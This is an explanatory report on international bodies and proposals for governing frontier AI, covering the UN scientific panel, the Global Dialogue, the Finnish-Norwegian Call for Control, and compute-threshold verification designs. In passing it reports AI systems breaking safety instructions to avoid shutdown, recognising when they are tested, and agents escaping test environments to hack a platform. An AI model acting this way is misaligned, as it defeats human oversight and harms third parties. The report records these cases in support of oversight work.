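# International bodies open to all states and the oversight of emerging technology risks

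## What bodies open to all states are and what they can do

A universal-membership body is an international organisation or treaty body that any state may join, whether or not all have joined. The United Nations, with 193 member states, is the best known. Others have narrower fields, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets common standards for civil flight, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits. Some are older than the UN, including the ITU, which dates from 1865, and the International Labour Organization (ILO), which dates from 1919.

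Governments, researchers and companies disagree about whether international bodies open to all states should also oversee emerging technologies, especially frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Much of that disagreement depends on what the existing bodies can already do and where their authority ends.

The Group of Seven (G7), by contrast, is a closed group of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part. The G7 has no founding treaty and no procedure for states to apply, so its members decide whom to invite. Seven governments with similar interests can agree on a text far more easily than the UN's 193 members can, but the text commits only those seven.

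### Open to all, joined by fewer

Bodies open to all states differ in their entry requirements. A state joins the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention by depositing a document in London, Moscow or Washington, with no waiting period or approval. The IAEA's Statute requires the Agency's Board to recommend an applicant and its General Conference to approve it, though the applicant need not belong to the UN. Article 4 of the United Nations Charter opens UN membership to all "peace-loving" states that accept the Charter's obligations and can carry them out. The General Assembly admits them, but only on the recommendation of the Security Council, where five states hold a veto.

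Few of these bodies include every state. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 parties, according to the Arms Control Association. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither. For the Biological Weapons Convention, a UN background document by the convention's Implementation Support Unit, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), lists 189 parties and four states that have only signed. *Biological weapons and health security threats*, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, gives 190 parties. Both counts include Comoros and Kiribati, which joined in 2025.

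A body with many members can still lack the state that matters most. Of the 195 states in the IAEA's *States' Participation in Major Agreements* (2026), 13 are not members of the Agency. Most of these are small countries with little or no nuclear industry, such as Andorra and Tuvalu, but one is North Korea, which joined in 1974, left in 1994 and has since built and tested nuclear weapons. An AI body with 190 members would have a similar gap if the United States or China stayed out, since most of the leading developers are based in those two countries.

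### Answering to others

A state is accountable when it must answer to others for its conduct and may face consequences, which range from public criticism to sanctions. Losing voting rights falls between the two. In May 2026, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed to suspend the voting rights of the United States from May 2027 if about $280 million in dues for 2024 and 2025 stays unpaid, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA's Voting Rights, Retains Iran's*. Iran had faced the same penalty and kept its vote by catching up on its debts. The threat has so far not persuaded the United States to pay. The country has announced that it is leaving the WHO anyway, and losing a vote gives a state little reason to pay if it no longer wants a say in the organisation.

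Universal-membership bodies hold states to account, or try to, in three ways.

**Reviewing compliance.** A compliance review is a regular check of whether a state keeps its commitments. The UN Human Rights Council's Universal Periodic Review is a peer review, meaning that governments check one another. Each UN member reports on its human rights record about every five years, and other governments question it and make recommendations, which it can accept or merely note. Some reviews also include verification, which means gathering evidence, by inspection or technical means, that a declaration is true and complete. IAEA inspectors do this when they count nuclear material under safeguards, the Agency's system of accounting, monitoring and inspection. Reviews based only on reports depend on states submitting them. At the 2022 review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention, only two Middle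 Eastern states, Qatar and Saudi Arabia, submitted reports on their compliance, though nineteen states in the region now belong to the treaty.

**Investigating complaints and alleged breaches.** A complaint is a formal claim by a state, group or person that a state has broken a rule, brought to a body entitled to hear it. A party to the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of keeping a weapons programme can first ask for consultations under Article V. If those don't satisfy it, it can ask the Security Council to investigate under Article VI, and all parties have promised to cooperate with any investigation the Council opens. Investigators may then have to determine whether a breach occurred and, separately, who committed it. An official finding of who committed a breach is called an attribution, and a body with authority to decide whether a breach occurred does not always have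 authority to attribute it.

**Convening states.** A body can also call governments together, for ordinary business or to address a new danger. The ITU holds a conference of all its members every four years. The ITU's agenda for the conference in Doha on 9 to 27 November 2026 included electing the union's leadership and agreeing its finances for 2028 to 2031. In 2025, the General Assembly used the same power for AI when it created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel), a group of 40 experts who assess evidence and do not regulate, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue), a recurring meeting of all states and other participants.

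### Where the authority comes from

A state that joins a treaty consents to the duties in it. The body that runs the treaty has power over that state only within its mandate, the written authority it gets from a treaty or resolution. Drafters wrote these mandates to leave room for sovereignty. The IAEA's Statute requires it to act with due regard for the sovereign rights of states, and Article 2 of the UN Charter bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", except through the Security Council's enforcement measures. A government that regards its AI industry as a domestic matter can therefore cite the Charter, at least until it signs a treaty that makes some part of that industry an international concern.

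States can also withdraw their consent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, lets a party leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have threatened its supreme interests. In October 2026, when Iran was still a party, a member of its parliament said that withdrawal was on parliament's agenda, according to Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?* The Associated Press' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel* (2026) lists WHO and the Human Rights Council among the bodies the United States has already left and reports that it is considering leaving others. Nicaragua has announced withdrawals from UN bodies for education, labour, human rights and migration but keeps its ties to the organisations that lend it money, according to Gutiérrez's *La estrategia del "mendigo apestoso" de Ortega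 y Murillo* (2026).

WHO's constitution has no withdrawal clause, which makes leaving untidy. Only the United States reserved a right to leave when it joined in 1948, provided it gave a year's notice and paid its dues in full. Argentina gave notice without any such right. In May 2026 the World Health Assembly took note of Argentina's letter and decided that no further action was "desirable" for now. *World Health Assembly Declines to Recognize Argentina's Withdrawal From WHO* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) describes a deliberate ambiguity, in which WHO treats states that leave as inactive members who can return without applying again. WHO treated seven Soviet-bloc states this way after they left in 1949 and 1950, and they later came back. This practice makes it easier to return, but it does not make an absent government carry out anything.

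Every UN member has one vote in the General Assembly, and none has a veto. The Charter allows the Assembly to discuss any matter within the Charter's scope, but the Assembly can mostly only make recommendations to states. Médecins Sans Frontières' *General Assembly (GA)* lists the exceptions, which all concern the running of the UN itself: the regular budget, elections to the Security Council and the Economic and Social Council, and the admission, suspension or expulsion of members. The Assembly can also create new organs under Article 22, as it did with the Human Rights Council, but it cannot give them powers over states that it lacks itself. A body created by resolution alone can therefore study, question and advise a government but cannot compel it.

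Recommendations can still have influence beyond the body that adopts them. The Better World Campaign's *UN System, Explained* (2025) credits Assembly resolutions with "political and moral clout" and reports that in 2024 the United States led the Assembly to a resolution on the safe use of AI that built on a framework UNESCO's members had adopted in 2021. This clout works mainly on governments that care what others think of them.

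The Security Council has enforcement powers that the General Assembly lacks. Under Article 25 of the Charter, all UN members agree to carry out its decisions. Once it finds a threat to the peace, it can order states to cut trade, transport and communications with an offender, and it can go on to use force. But only fifteen states sit on it. Ten are elected for two-year terms, and China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members. Any permanent member can veto a proposal that is not procedural. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on enforcement, so a permanent member can veto measures against itself. This seriously limits what the Council can do about frontier AI, because the United States and China are the two states whose conduct matters most.

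### How a decision passes and who pays for it

States in these bodies decide by majority vote or by consensus. The General Assembly needs a two-thirds majority of members present and voting for important questions, such as peace and security or the budget, and a simple majority for other questions. Under consensus, a decision passes only if no participating state formally objects. A state with reservations can let the text through and voice them afterwards.

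The General Assembly usually adopts resolutions by consensus, but it can also vote. One state can prevent consensus by asking for a vote, but if the other 192 agree on the text, the Assembly can still adopt it. About 80% of its resolutions pass without a vote, according to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, which defends the practice on the ground that states are less likely to carry out a non-binding recommendation if they did not vote for it. A 2005 report by Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, criticised the Assembly for resolutions that reflected "the lowest common denominator" of opinions, according to PBS News' *What is the UN General Assembly and what does it do?* Both points are fair, since seeking consensus widens support for a text but weakens it.

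When a body decides only by consensus, a single state can block any decision. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group in 2022 to propose ways of strengthening the treaty, including compliance and verification. They gave it fifteen meeting days a year and urged it to finish before the end of 2025. The group must adopt its report by consensus, and at its sixth session, in August 2025, it was still discussing draft recommendations from its chair.

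These bodies are funded by assessed and voluntary contributions. An assessed contribution is the share of a body's budget that a member is legally bound to pay. The General Assembly divides the UN's costs among its members this way, and a state that owes two full years of dues loses its Assembly vote unless the Assembly accepts that the failure to pay was beyond the state's control. A voluntary contribution is a gift, often tied to a purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention depends on both. Its parties pay for meetings according to the UN's scale and fund a support unit of four staff, while the European Union paid for a regional workshop in Qatar in 2024 and a fellowship for young scientists. Donors can stop giving at any time and have a large say in how their money is used. Assessed contributions are steadier in principle, but members do not always pay them, as the unpaid American dues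 at WHO show.

### The main bodies compared

The table below gives membership as of late 2026. The Human Rights Council is the only body listed that is not open to all states. It has 47 elected seats, but its reviews cover every UN member. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the Chemical Weapons Convention.

| Body | Members | Technology it touches | Reviews compliance? | Takes up complaints or alleged breaches? | Convenes states? |
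|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | 193 | Any, including AI | Only through the Human Rights Council | Partly: can discuss a dispute and recommend | Yes |
| Human Rights Council | 47 elected seats | Surveillance and digital tools, as they affect rights | Yes: peer review of all UN members | Yes: from individuals and groups as well as states | Yes |
| IAEA | 182 | Nuclear material and reactors | Yes, with inspection | Yes: its Board can report a state to the Security Council | Yes |
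| OPCW | 193 | Toxic chemicals and their ingredients | Yes, with inspection | Yes: can examine alleged chemical attacks | Yes |
| ICAO | 193 | Aircraft, air navigation, drones | Yes: safety and security audits | Yes: its Council hears disputes between states | Yes |
| ITU | 194 | Radio, satellites, telecoms networks | Partly: checks frequency and satellite filings against its rules | Yes: a board considers cases of radio interference | Yes |
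| ILO | 187 | Machinery, chemicals and automation at work | Yes: experts examine regular reports | Yes: from states, unions and employers | Yes |
| WHO | 194 or fewer, in dispute | Pathogens, medicines, health technology | Partly: states report on their own readiness for outbreaks | Partly: can ask a state to confirm reports of an outbreak | Yes |
| UNESCO | 194 before departures at the end of 2026 | AI ethics, neurotechnology | Partly: states report on its recommendations | Partly: complaints about rights in its fields | Yes |

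Counts of WHO's membership differ. KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* counts 193 members, excluding the United States, while a former WHO legal counsel expects the UN to keep listing both the United States and Argentina. UNESCO will lose a member when the US withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026.

Every body in the table can call a meeting, but far fewer can send inspectors. Those that can, such as the IAEA and the OPCW, deal with physical things in known places. For AI, the closest thing to a compliance review is UNESCO's, in which states report on how they apply its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. That review covers the conduct of governments and has no inspectors.

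Four views have emerged on what to do about this. One is to make the United Nations the centre of oversight, because nearly every state is already a member. Another is to create an agency that would set standards and verify that states and developers meet them. These standards would include capability thresholds, which are defined levels of AI ability that trigger an agreed duty or response. A third, more sceptical view is that national governments should keep control and international bodies should only hold a limited dialogue. The fourth is to start with a small group of states that are ready to act and bring in the others later.

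## The case for the United Nations as the centre of oversight

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, argues that AI needs shared rules and that the UN is the place to work on them. China and many developing countries also support a strong UN role, though their reasons differ. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, gives the fullest statement of the case. Guterres proposed this expert group in 2020 and set it up in October 2023. Its members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, served in a personal capacity, and consulted more than 500 experts before publishing the report.

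### Why every state should have a say

AI companies draw minerals and training data from many countries and sell their systems across borders, so one developer's bad decision can cause harm in other countries. The Advisory Body concluded that neither markets nor single governments could manage this alone, and called it an "illusion" that any one state or group of states could control the technology. The argument is strongest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) noted in its preliminary report that developers cannot recall these models after release and can do almost nothing to stop misuse.

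The Panel's figures also give a reason to doubt that shared risk calls for universal control. In 2025, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models and institutions in China 35, against 13 in the rest of the world. The two governments could therefore regulate nearly nine in ten of these models where they are produced, without waiting for the other 191 UN member states. The Advisory Body answers that, in fairness, people should have a voice in decisions about a technology that affects them, and most of them live in neither country.

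The existing small groups give few states a voice in AI governance. The Advisory Body counted which states had taken part in seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the principles of the Group of 20 and the declarations from the AI safety summits at Bletchley and Seoul. Seven states had joined all of them and 118 had joined none, including 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African group and none of the 29 in its Western group. The count somewhat exaggerates the gap. One of the seven initiatives was a G7 ministers' statement, so only G7 members could have joined them all, and the Advisory Body left out regional agreements and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which had far wider membership. But the pattern has continued. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes how advanced economies moved in 2026 towards a harmonised framework among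 themselves, while France brought in India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt as partners.

Developing countries stress this point most. In February 2026 Uruguay spoke in the General Assembly for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries that negotiates together with China. It called for "comprehensive international frameworks" that would guarantee those countries a fair part in shaping AI governance, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Speaking separately, China's representative urged the AI panel to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries to develop and use AI, as a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. China's position is unusual because it is the second-largest AI power but speaks alongside countries that feel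 left behind. The UN's summary of its speech mentions no proposal for outside checks on leading developers, so China's support for the UN's role is weak evidence that it would accept UN oversight of its own companies.

Supporters also expect states to obey rules more readily if they helped to write them. The Advisory Body wrote of a "social contract" that would secure "global buy-in". It also argued that if some states stay outside the rules, developers can move there, and other governments may then weaken their own rules to keep them. This is plausible, but neither the Advisory Body nor the Panel offers much evidence for it in the case of AI. The Panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument and found that their real-world effects are rarely measured. The Advisory Body itself noted that good norms had been necessary but not sufficient in the case of nuclear weapons.

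The last argument is that the United Nations can give all states access to shared scientific expertise. Most governments, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier AI, and their experts mainly see the test results that developers choose to share. A common scientific body would let all states "engage on an equal footing", Guterres said in the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). When the Panel reported, he told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026). These aims conflict because good evidence takes time, and the Panel warned of an "evidence dilemma", in which proof of a danger may arrive too late for governments to act on it.

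### The agency that the Advisory Body postponed

The Advisory Body made seven recommendations: a scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, an exchange for AI standards, a network to train officials and researchers, a global fund, a framework for training data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. None of these would have power to inspect a developer or penalise a state. The members also considered a new international agency, as their terms of reference required, but decided not to recommend one for the time being. They concluded that no one had yet made the case for an agency with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation.

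They did set out when that judgement should change. If the risks of AI became "more serious, and more concentrated", states might need a stronger institution. Possible triggers were the prospect of developers building systems that no one could control or contain, the deployment of systems that no one could trace to a person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence", which the members did not see in the AI of 2024. The agency could then set safety standards, monitor dangerous systems, investigate incidents and verify that states met their obligations. They added that waiting for a threat to appear might make any response too late.

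They suggested that the scientific panel could commission research on this question, but the General Assembly did not give the Panel that task. In July 2026 the Panel reported that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI were lacking, and that AI systems had violated safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down. These findings come close to the prospect of uncontrollable systems that the Advisory Body had described, but no UN body is responsible for deciding whether its condition has been met.

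### What resolution 79/325 allows

In September 2024 the General Assembly promised a scientific panel and a dialogue as part of the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology. It created both by consensus on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325 (UN General Assembly, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, 2025).

Under clause 1 of the resolution, the Panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They publish one summary report a year, which must be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and can add thematic briefs when they think fit, as they did in September 2026 after an AI incident. They elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and brief the Assembly up to twice a year. Their job is to synthesise and analyse existing research, so they have no right to test a model or demand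 data from a company. Clause 2 requires candidates and members to disclose conflicts of interest. Under clause 3, the Secretary-General runs an open call and recommends a list of members for the Assembly to appoint. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve.

Clause 4 creates the Dialogue as a platform for governments and others "to discuss international cooperation" and share what they have learned. Its seven topics include safe and trustworthy AI, gaps in capacity, human rights, human oversight and open-source software. The Advisory Body had also wanted states to use their meetings to share information about serious AI incidents, but this is not among the topics. Clause 5 limits the Dialogue to two days a year, whereas the Advisory Body had proposed two meetings a year. Under clause 7, the President of the Assembly appoints two co-chairs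 for each Dialogue, who choose the main topics and write a summary. These clauses do not provide for votes, negotiated declarations or reviews of what states have done.

Clause 8 goes a little further by requiring the co-chairs of the second Dialogue to consult governments with the aim of agreeing "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance. Clause 9 encourages UN agencies to use the results in their capacity-building work, while clauses 10 and 11 leave the Panel and Dialogue to be funded from existing UN resources and voluntary contributions. Under clause 12, the Assembly may decide during its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, whether to continue the arrangement. The current Panel members' terms run until February 2029, so the Assembly could change the Panel's mandate while they are still serving.

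The preamble excludes military AI from the work of both bodies, so the Panel left out autonomous weapons and any military misuse of chemical and biological technology. This is a serious gap, because a hospital and an army can use the same general-purpose model. The Advisory Body had noted that general-purpose AI, unlike aircraft, cannot easily be separated into civil and military types.

### Choosing the scientists

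More than 2,600 people applied for the 40 places on the scientific panel. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly appoints 40 members to independent int'l scientific panel* (2026), and Guterres sent his list to the Assembly. The members have 37 nationalities, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

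On 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote and objected to the Panel, calling it a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 member states did not vote. Ukraine supported the Panel but had reservations about the expert Russia had nominated, citing the expert's alleged links to Russian state institutions.

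Some critics worry about this kind of government influence. Iran had insisted that the choice of experts stay "firmly under the authority of Member States", according to Tech Policy Press' *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue*. An early draft of the resolution proposed an independent committee to help oversee appointments. Global Partners Digital (2025), a human rights group, complained that negotiators had replaced it with a process that gave states more control. Under the final text, the Secretary-General draws up the shortlist and the Assembly decides.

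Industry could also put pressure on the Panel. Four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* by Tony Oweke, who had negotiated for the developing countries' bloc. Disclosure rules reveal such ties but do not remove them. Oweke also notes that governments could not agree on working procedures for the Panel, so its members had to write their own. Britain urged them to publish those rules, including how they would handle disagreements.

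In reply, supporters point to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments and served as a model for the UN. Governments have more control over the IPCC than over the AI Panel. They help to define the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summary for policymakers line by line. The AI Panel's members state that they had full discretion over the content of their preliminary report. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* questioned whether states might still filter later reports and whether the Panel sets its own agenda. The resolution partly settles these questions, since Panel members decide when to issue a brief and no clause requires governments to approve a report.

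The IPCC's experience suggests that a scientific body can survive mistakes. After journalists found errors in its fourth assessment, the IPCC accepted an outside review and changed how it prepares reports, describes uncertainty and corrects errors, as its *Review of Principles* records. But the IPCC's slow procedures give it an advantage over the AI Panel, because a government cannot easily disown a text it has approved line by line. The United States can dismiss the Panel's findings as the work of a body it voted against. Climate policy also fits poorly with the claim that shared evidence leads to action. The Advisory Body itself cited climate change as a case in which the world had "tragically" passed risks on to future generations.

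### What the Panel found

The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the Assembly appointed its members. The Panel mainly warned that AI capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, some models can recognise when they are being tested, and there is no common system of outside verification. The report also describes power as highly concentrated. In 2025, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, China had 15% and all other countries had 10%.

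The Panel was more cautious on other questions. It could not say whether gains on individual tasks would raise productivity across whole economies, or how much AI raises the risk that someone deliberately starts a pandemic. It cited conflicting evidence on jobs. Employment among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by about 15% in relative terms, while Danish data showed almost no effect.

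The report gives modest support to the case for the UN. It calls for sustained dialogue between developers, governments and scientists, and describes a UN platform as "one promising option", complementary to AI summits, standards bodies and other venues. This falls well short of a call to make the UN the centre of oversight, though the members' mandate barred them from prescribing policy. The annual schedule is also slow for this subject. By one estimate in the report, the length of software task that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months, or two to three times between annual reports.

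### Two days in Geneva

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside the ITU's AI for Good summit. Delegations came from 163 countries, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants. By any of these counts, the meeting answered the complaint about empty seats. Only 75 UN members had joined any of the seven initiatives the Advisory Body counted, so more than 80 of the delegations in Geneva came from states outside all of them.

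The results were more limited. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair, had hoped that the meeting would "spark AI's San Francisco moment", according to IT-Online (2026), a reference to the 1945 conference that produced the UN Charter. The meeting produced a summary by its two co-chairs. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs saw views converging: AI's promise for development, the persistent divides between countries, the protection of human rights and children, and the need for cooperation because no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone. States made no commitments by agreeing with these points. The four areas do not include capability thresholds or checks on developers.

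Some participants wanted more, including the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries. Its statement, *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), called for commitments "backed by financing & measurable progress". Critics say the problem is the design, because a two-day annual meeting that cannot make decisions can hardly oversee companies that release new models every few months.

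The Advisory Body argued in 2024 that regular talks between countries that do not think alike would build habits of cooperation that governments could use in a crisis. It compared the link between the Panel and the Dialogue to that between the IPCC and the UN's annual climate conference. However, the Dialogue is based on a resolution and lacks a treaty like the 1992 framework convention, under which governments at the climate conference can adopt decisions and negotiate further agreements.

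Its next meeting, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a somewhat larger task, because clause 8 requires the co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, to seek those common understandings among governments. Any text the governments agree on will go to the Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact, where they can decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue should continue.

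## The case for a new agency that can set standards and verify

On 21 September 2026, eleven weeks after the Geneva Dialogue, a group of leaders asked for something stronger. President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" (the Call) as governments gathered in New York for the General Assembly. The signatories warned that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and broken into real-world systems. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports, for example, that in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's autonomous agents escaped from its test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

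### What the leaders asked for

The leaders want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols that require testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and give every region access to trusted evaluation. They also ask UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

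This wording commits the leaders to little. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the Call is not binding, defines no thresholds and creates no agency. Even "enable verification" is loose, since an agency could do that by training national inspectors without sending its own. The leaders also did not ask for a pause or slowdown.

The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) carried 22 names at launch, which many news reports counted as 22 countries. The names represent 20 countries and the European Commission, whose president, Ursula von der Leyen, signed. Finland appears twice, through President Stubb and Prime Minister Petteri Orpo. Eleven of the 20 countries are in northern, western or eastern Europe, and the other nine are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore,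 South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Nine more countries signed soon afterwards, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*. More than 30 states had joined by 28 October, according to Deschide.md's *Maia Sandu convoacă Consiliul Național de Securitate, în urma atacului cibernetic*, but the United States and China had not.

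In a Politico interview relayed by the Greek news site Enikos, the two founders left open where the institution would belong. Stubb preferred an agency like the IAEA inside the UN, but he did not want some governments to reject the idea merely because of the UN connection. Støre hoped that the G7 and Britain's coming presidency of the Group of 20 (G20) would take up the work, since he considered both groups more focused than the UN. The choice matters because the G20 includes both the United States and China, while the G7 does not include China. An agency that began in either group would still need a way to admit all other states.

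Leaders and ministers from 31 countries met online on 28 October to take the Call forward. Experts from interested states will discuss possible international mechanisms, according to Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate*. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested starting with a pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents, including near misses, as aviation does. States could run such a scheme without a new agency, but they would depend on companies to report honestly.

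In November 2026, ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, signed a voluntary declaration led by France. They agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. Google and Meta had not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, did not object to the text but predicted in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that it would fail without regulators to follow up. Supporters of an agency make the same argument about promises between governments.

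### Why rivals might want inspectors

Two rival states might both want to slow their AI development, but only if each could be sure that the other was slowing down too. A meeting such as the Dialogue cannot provide that assurance, because a state that planned to cheat would make the same promises as an honest one. To tell the two apart, a state would need evidence from inside its rival's data centres.

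Verification can deter cheating without catching every breach. Let *G* be what a state would gain from an undetected breach, *L* what it would lose if others found out, and *p* the probability that they do. The state can expect to gain from cheating only if (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*. If *L* is three times *G*, inspectors who catch slightly more than one breach in four are enough to make the expected loss greater than the expected gain.

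This argument is weaker if *G* is large. A state that expected a few months of secret training to give it a lasting military lead might accept a high risk of exposure, and a later penalty would not take the lead away. Inspectors would have to find the breach before the state gained that lead.

A letter published in July 2026 made a similar argument, calling for tools to verify that a slowdown was happening and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time, according to Fortune (2026). The usual objection to a slowdown is that it would give China the lead. Some experts suggest a deal like those in nuclear arms control, in which both sides accept limits and checks.

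### How the agency would work

Researchers had published designs for such a body well before the Call. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed the proposals and sorted them into seven models, including separate models for coordinating regulation, enforcing standards and responding to emergencies. The Call's institution would have to do all three jobs, which few existing organisations combine.

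*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposed four separate bodies. The first, a commission to build expert consensus, resembles the Panel that the UN has since created. The second, an Advanced AI Governance Organisation, is the closest to the Call. It would set international standards, help states to apply them and possibly monitor compliance. The third would widen access to advanced AI, and the fourth would bring researchers together to work on safety.

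The most detailed design is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers think that AI far more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction. The treaty would have states halt progress towards such systems, which goes well beyond the Call's aim. But an agency could use much of the same machinery to enforce a milder rule.

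The agency's members would be states, and each would pass laws binding the developers on its territory. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to lead a coalition that other states then join. Smaller states would need a reason to accept inspections. The IAEA offers its members help with peaceful nuclear technology, and an AI agency could similarly offer access to advanced models or safety expertise.

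A council of member states would take the political decisions, and a technical staff would do the daily work. The main difficulty is allocating the council's seats. The IAEA's 35-member Board reserves some places for the states most advanced in nuclear technology, and the United States and China would surely insist on something similar. A council that decided by majority could act against either of them, but if each had a veto, it could block action against itself, as permanent members of the Security Council can.

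Members would then declare what they have. Scher and colleagues start with computer chips, because only a few factories make the advanced ones and training a large model takes many of them. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips would have to sit in a facility that the agency monitors. The agency would also track new chips from the factory onwards. Inspectors would compare the chips in each facility with the declaration and check what the chips were computing. A state that suspected a hidden site could ask for a special inspection.

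The duties depend on thresholds. The signatories of the Call want capability thresholds, but Scher and colleagues mainly use computing thresholds, based on how many arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The table shows their limits and how long 16 H100s would take to reach each one, assuming that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| Operations used in training | Rule in the draft | Time needed on 16 H100s |
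|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No oversight | Up to 18 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The state declares the training and the agency monitors it | 18 days to 5 years |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited | More than 5 years |

The draft leaves small clusters alone because, as the last column shows, they would take so long to reach the prohibited level. Someone with 16 chips hidden in a basement would need five years, compared with about seven hours for a company with 100,000 chips.

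When inspectors found a discrepancy, the agency's staff would ask the state to explain it and report to the council, which would decide whether a breach had occurred. The draft's possible responses range from trade restrictions to cyberattacks on the offender's AI projects and, in extreme cases, the destruction of its hardware. Few governments would sign a treaty that might allow an attack on their own data centres. The Call has no comparable measures, and its signatories want the agency only to bring states together.

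### One model crosses the line

A training run of 8 × 10²³ operations on 1,000 H100s would fall inside the draft's monitored band, so the developer's government would declare the project in advance. The agency would check that the facility holds the declared number of chips and monitor the training, which would take about 23 days.

The model performs well and the developer wants to continue training it. Six more days would bring the total above 10²⁴ operations, which the draft forbids. Calling the extra work fine-tuning (later adjustment of a finished model) would not help, because Scher and colleagues cap fine-tuning separately at 10²³ operations, which the developer would reach in three days.

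If the developer carried on in secret, the agency would have those few days to notice. With 100,000 chips, the total would cross 10²⁴ after less than an hour and a half of extra training. The annual visits that suit a chemical warehouse would be useless here, so the agency would need instruments that monitor the chips continuously.

Now suppose that the developer stops at 8 × 10²³ operations as promised, but evaluators find that the model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The developer has not exceeded any computing limit. Under a capability threshold, this finding would trigger the agreed response, and the agency would call the member states together to decide what to do. A capability threshold can therefore catch a dangerous model that a computing limit misses, but only after someone has built it.

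The Call's demand for testing before deployment has a related gap. OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face from a test environment, so a check immediately before release would have come too late. An agency that watched only finished products would miss this kind of accident.

### Can states agree on what to measure?

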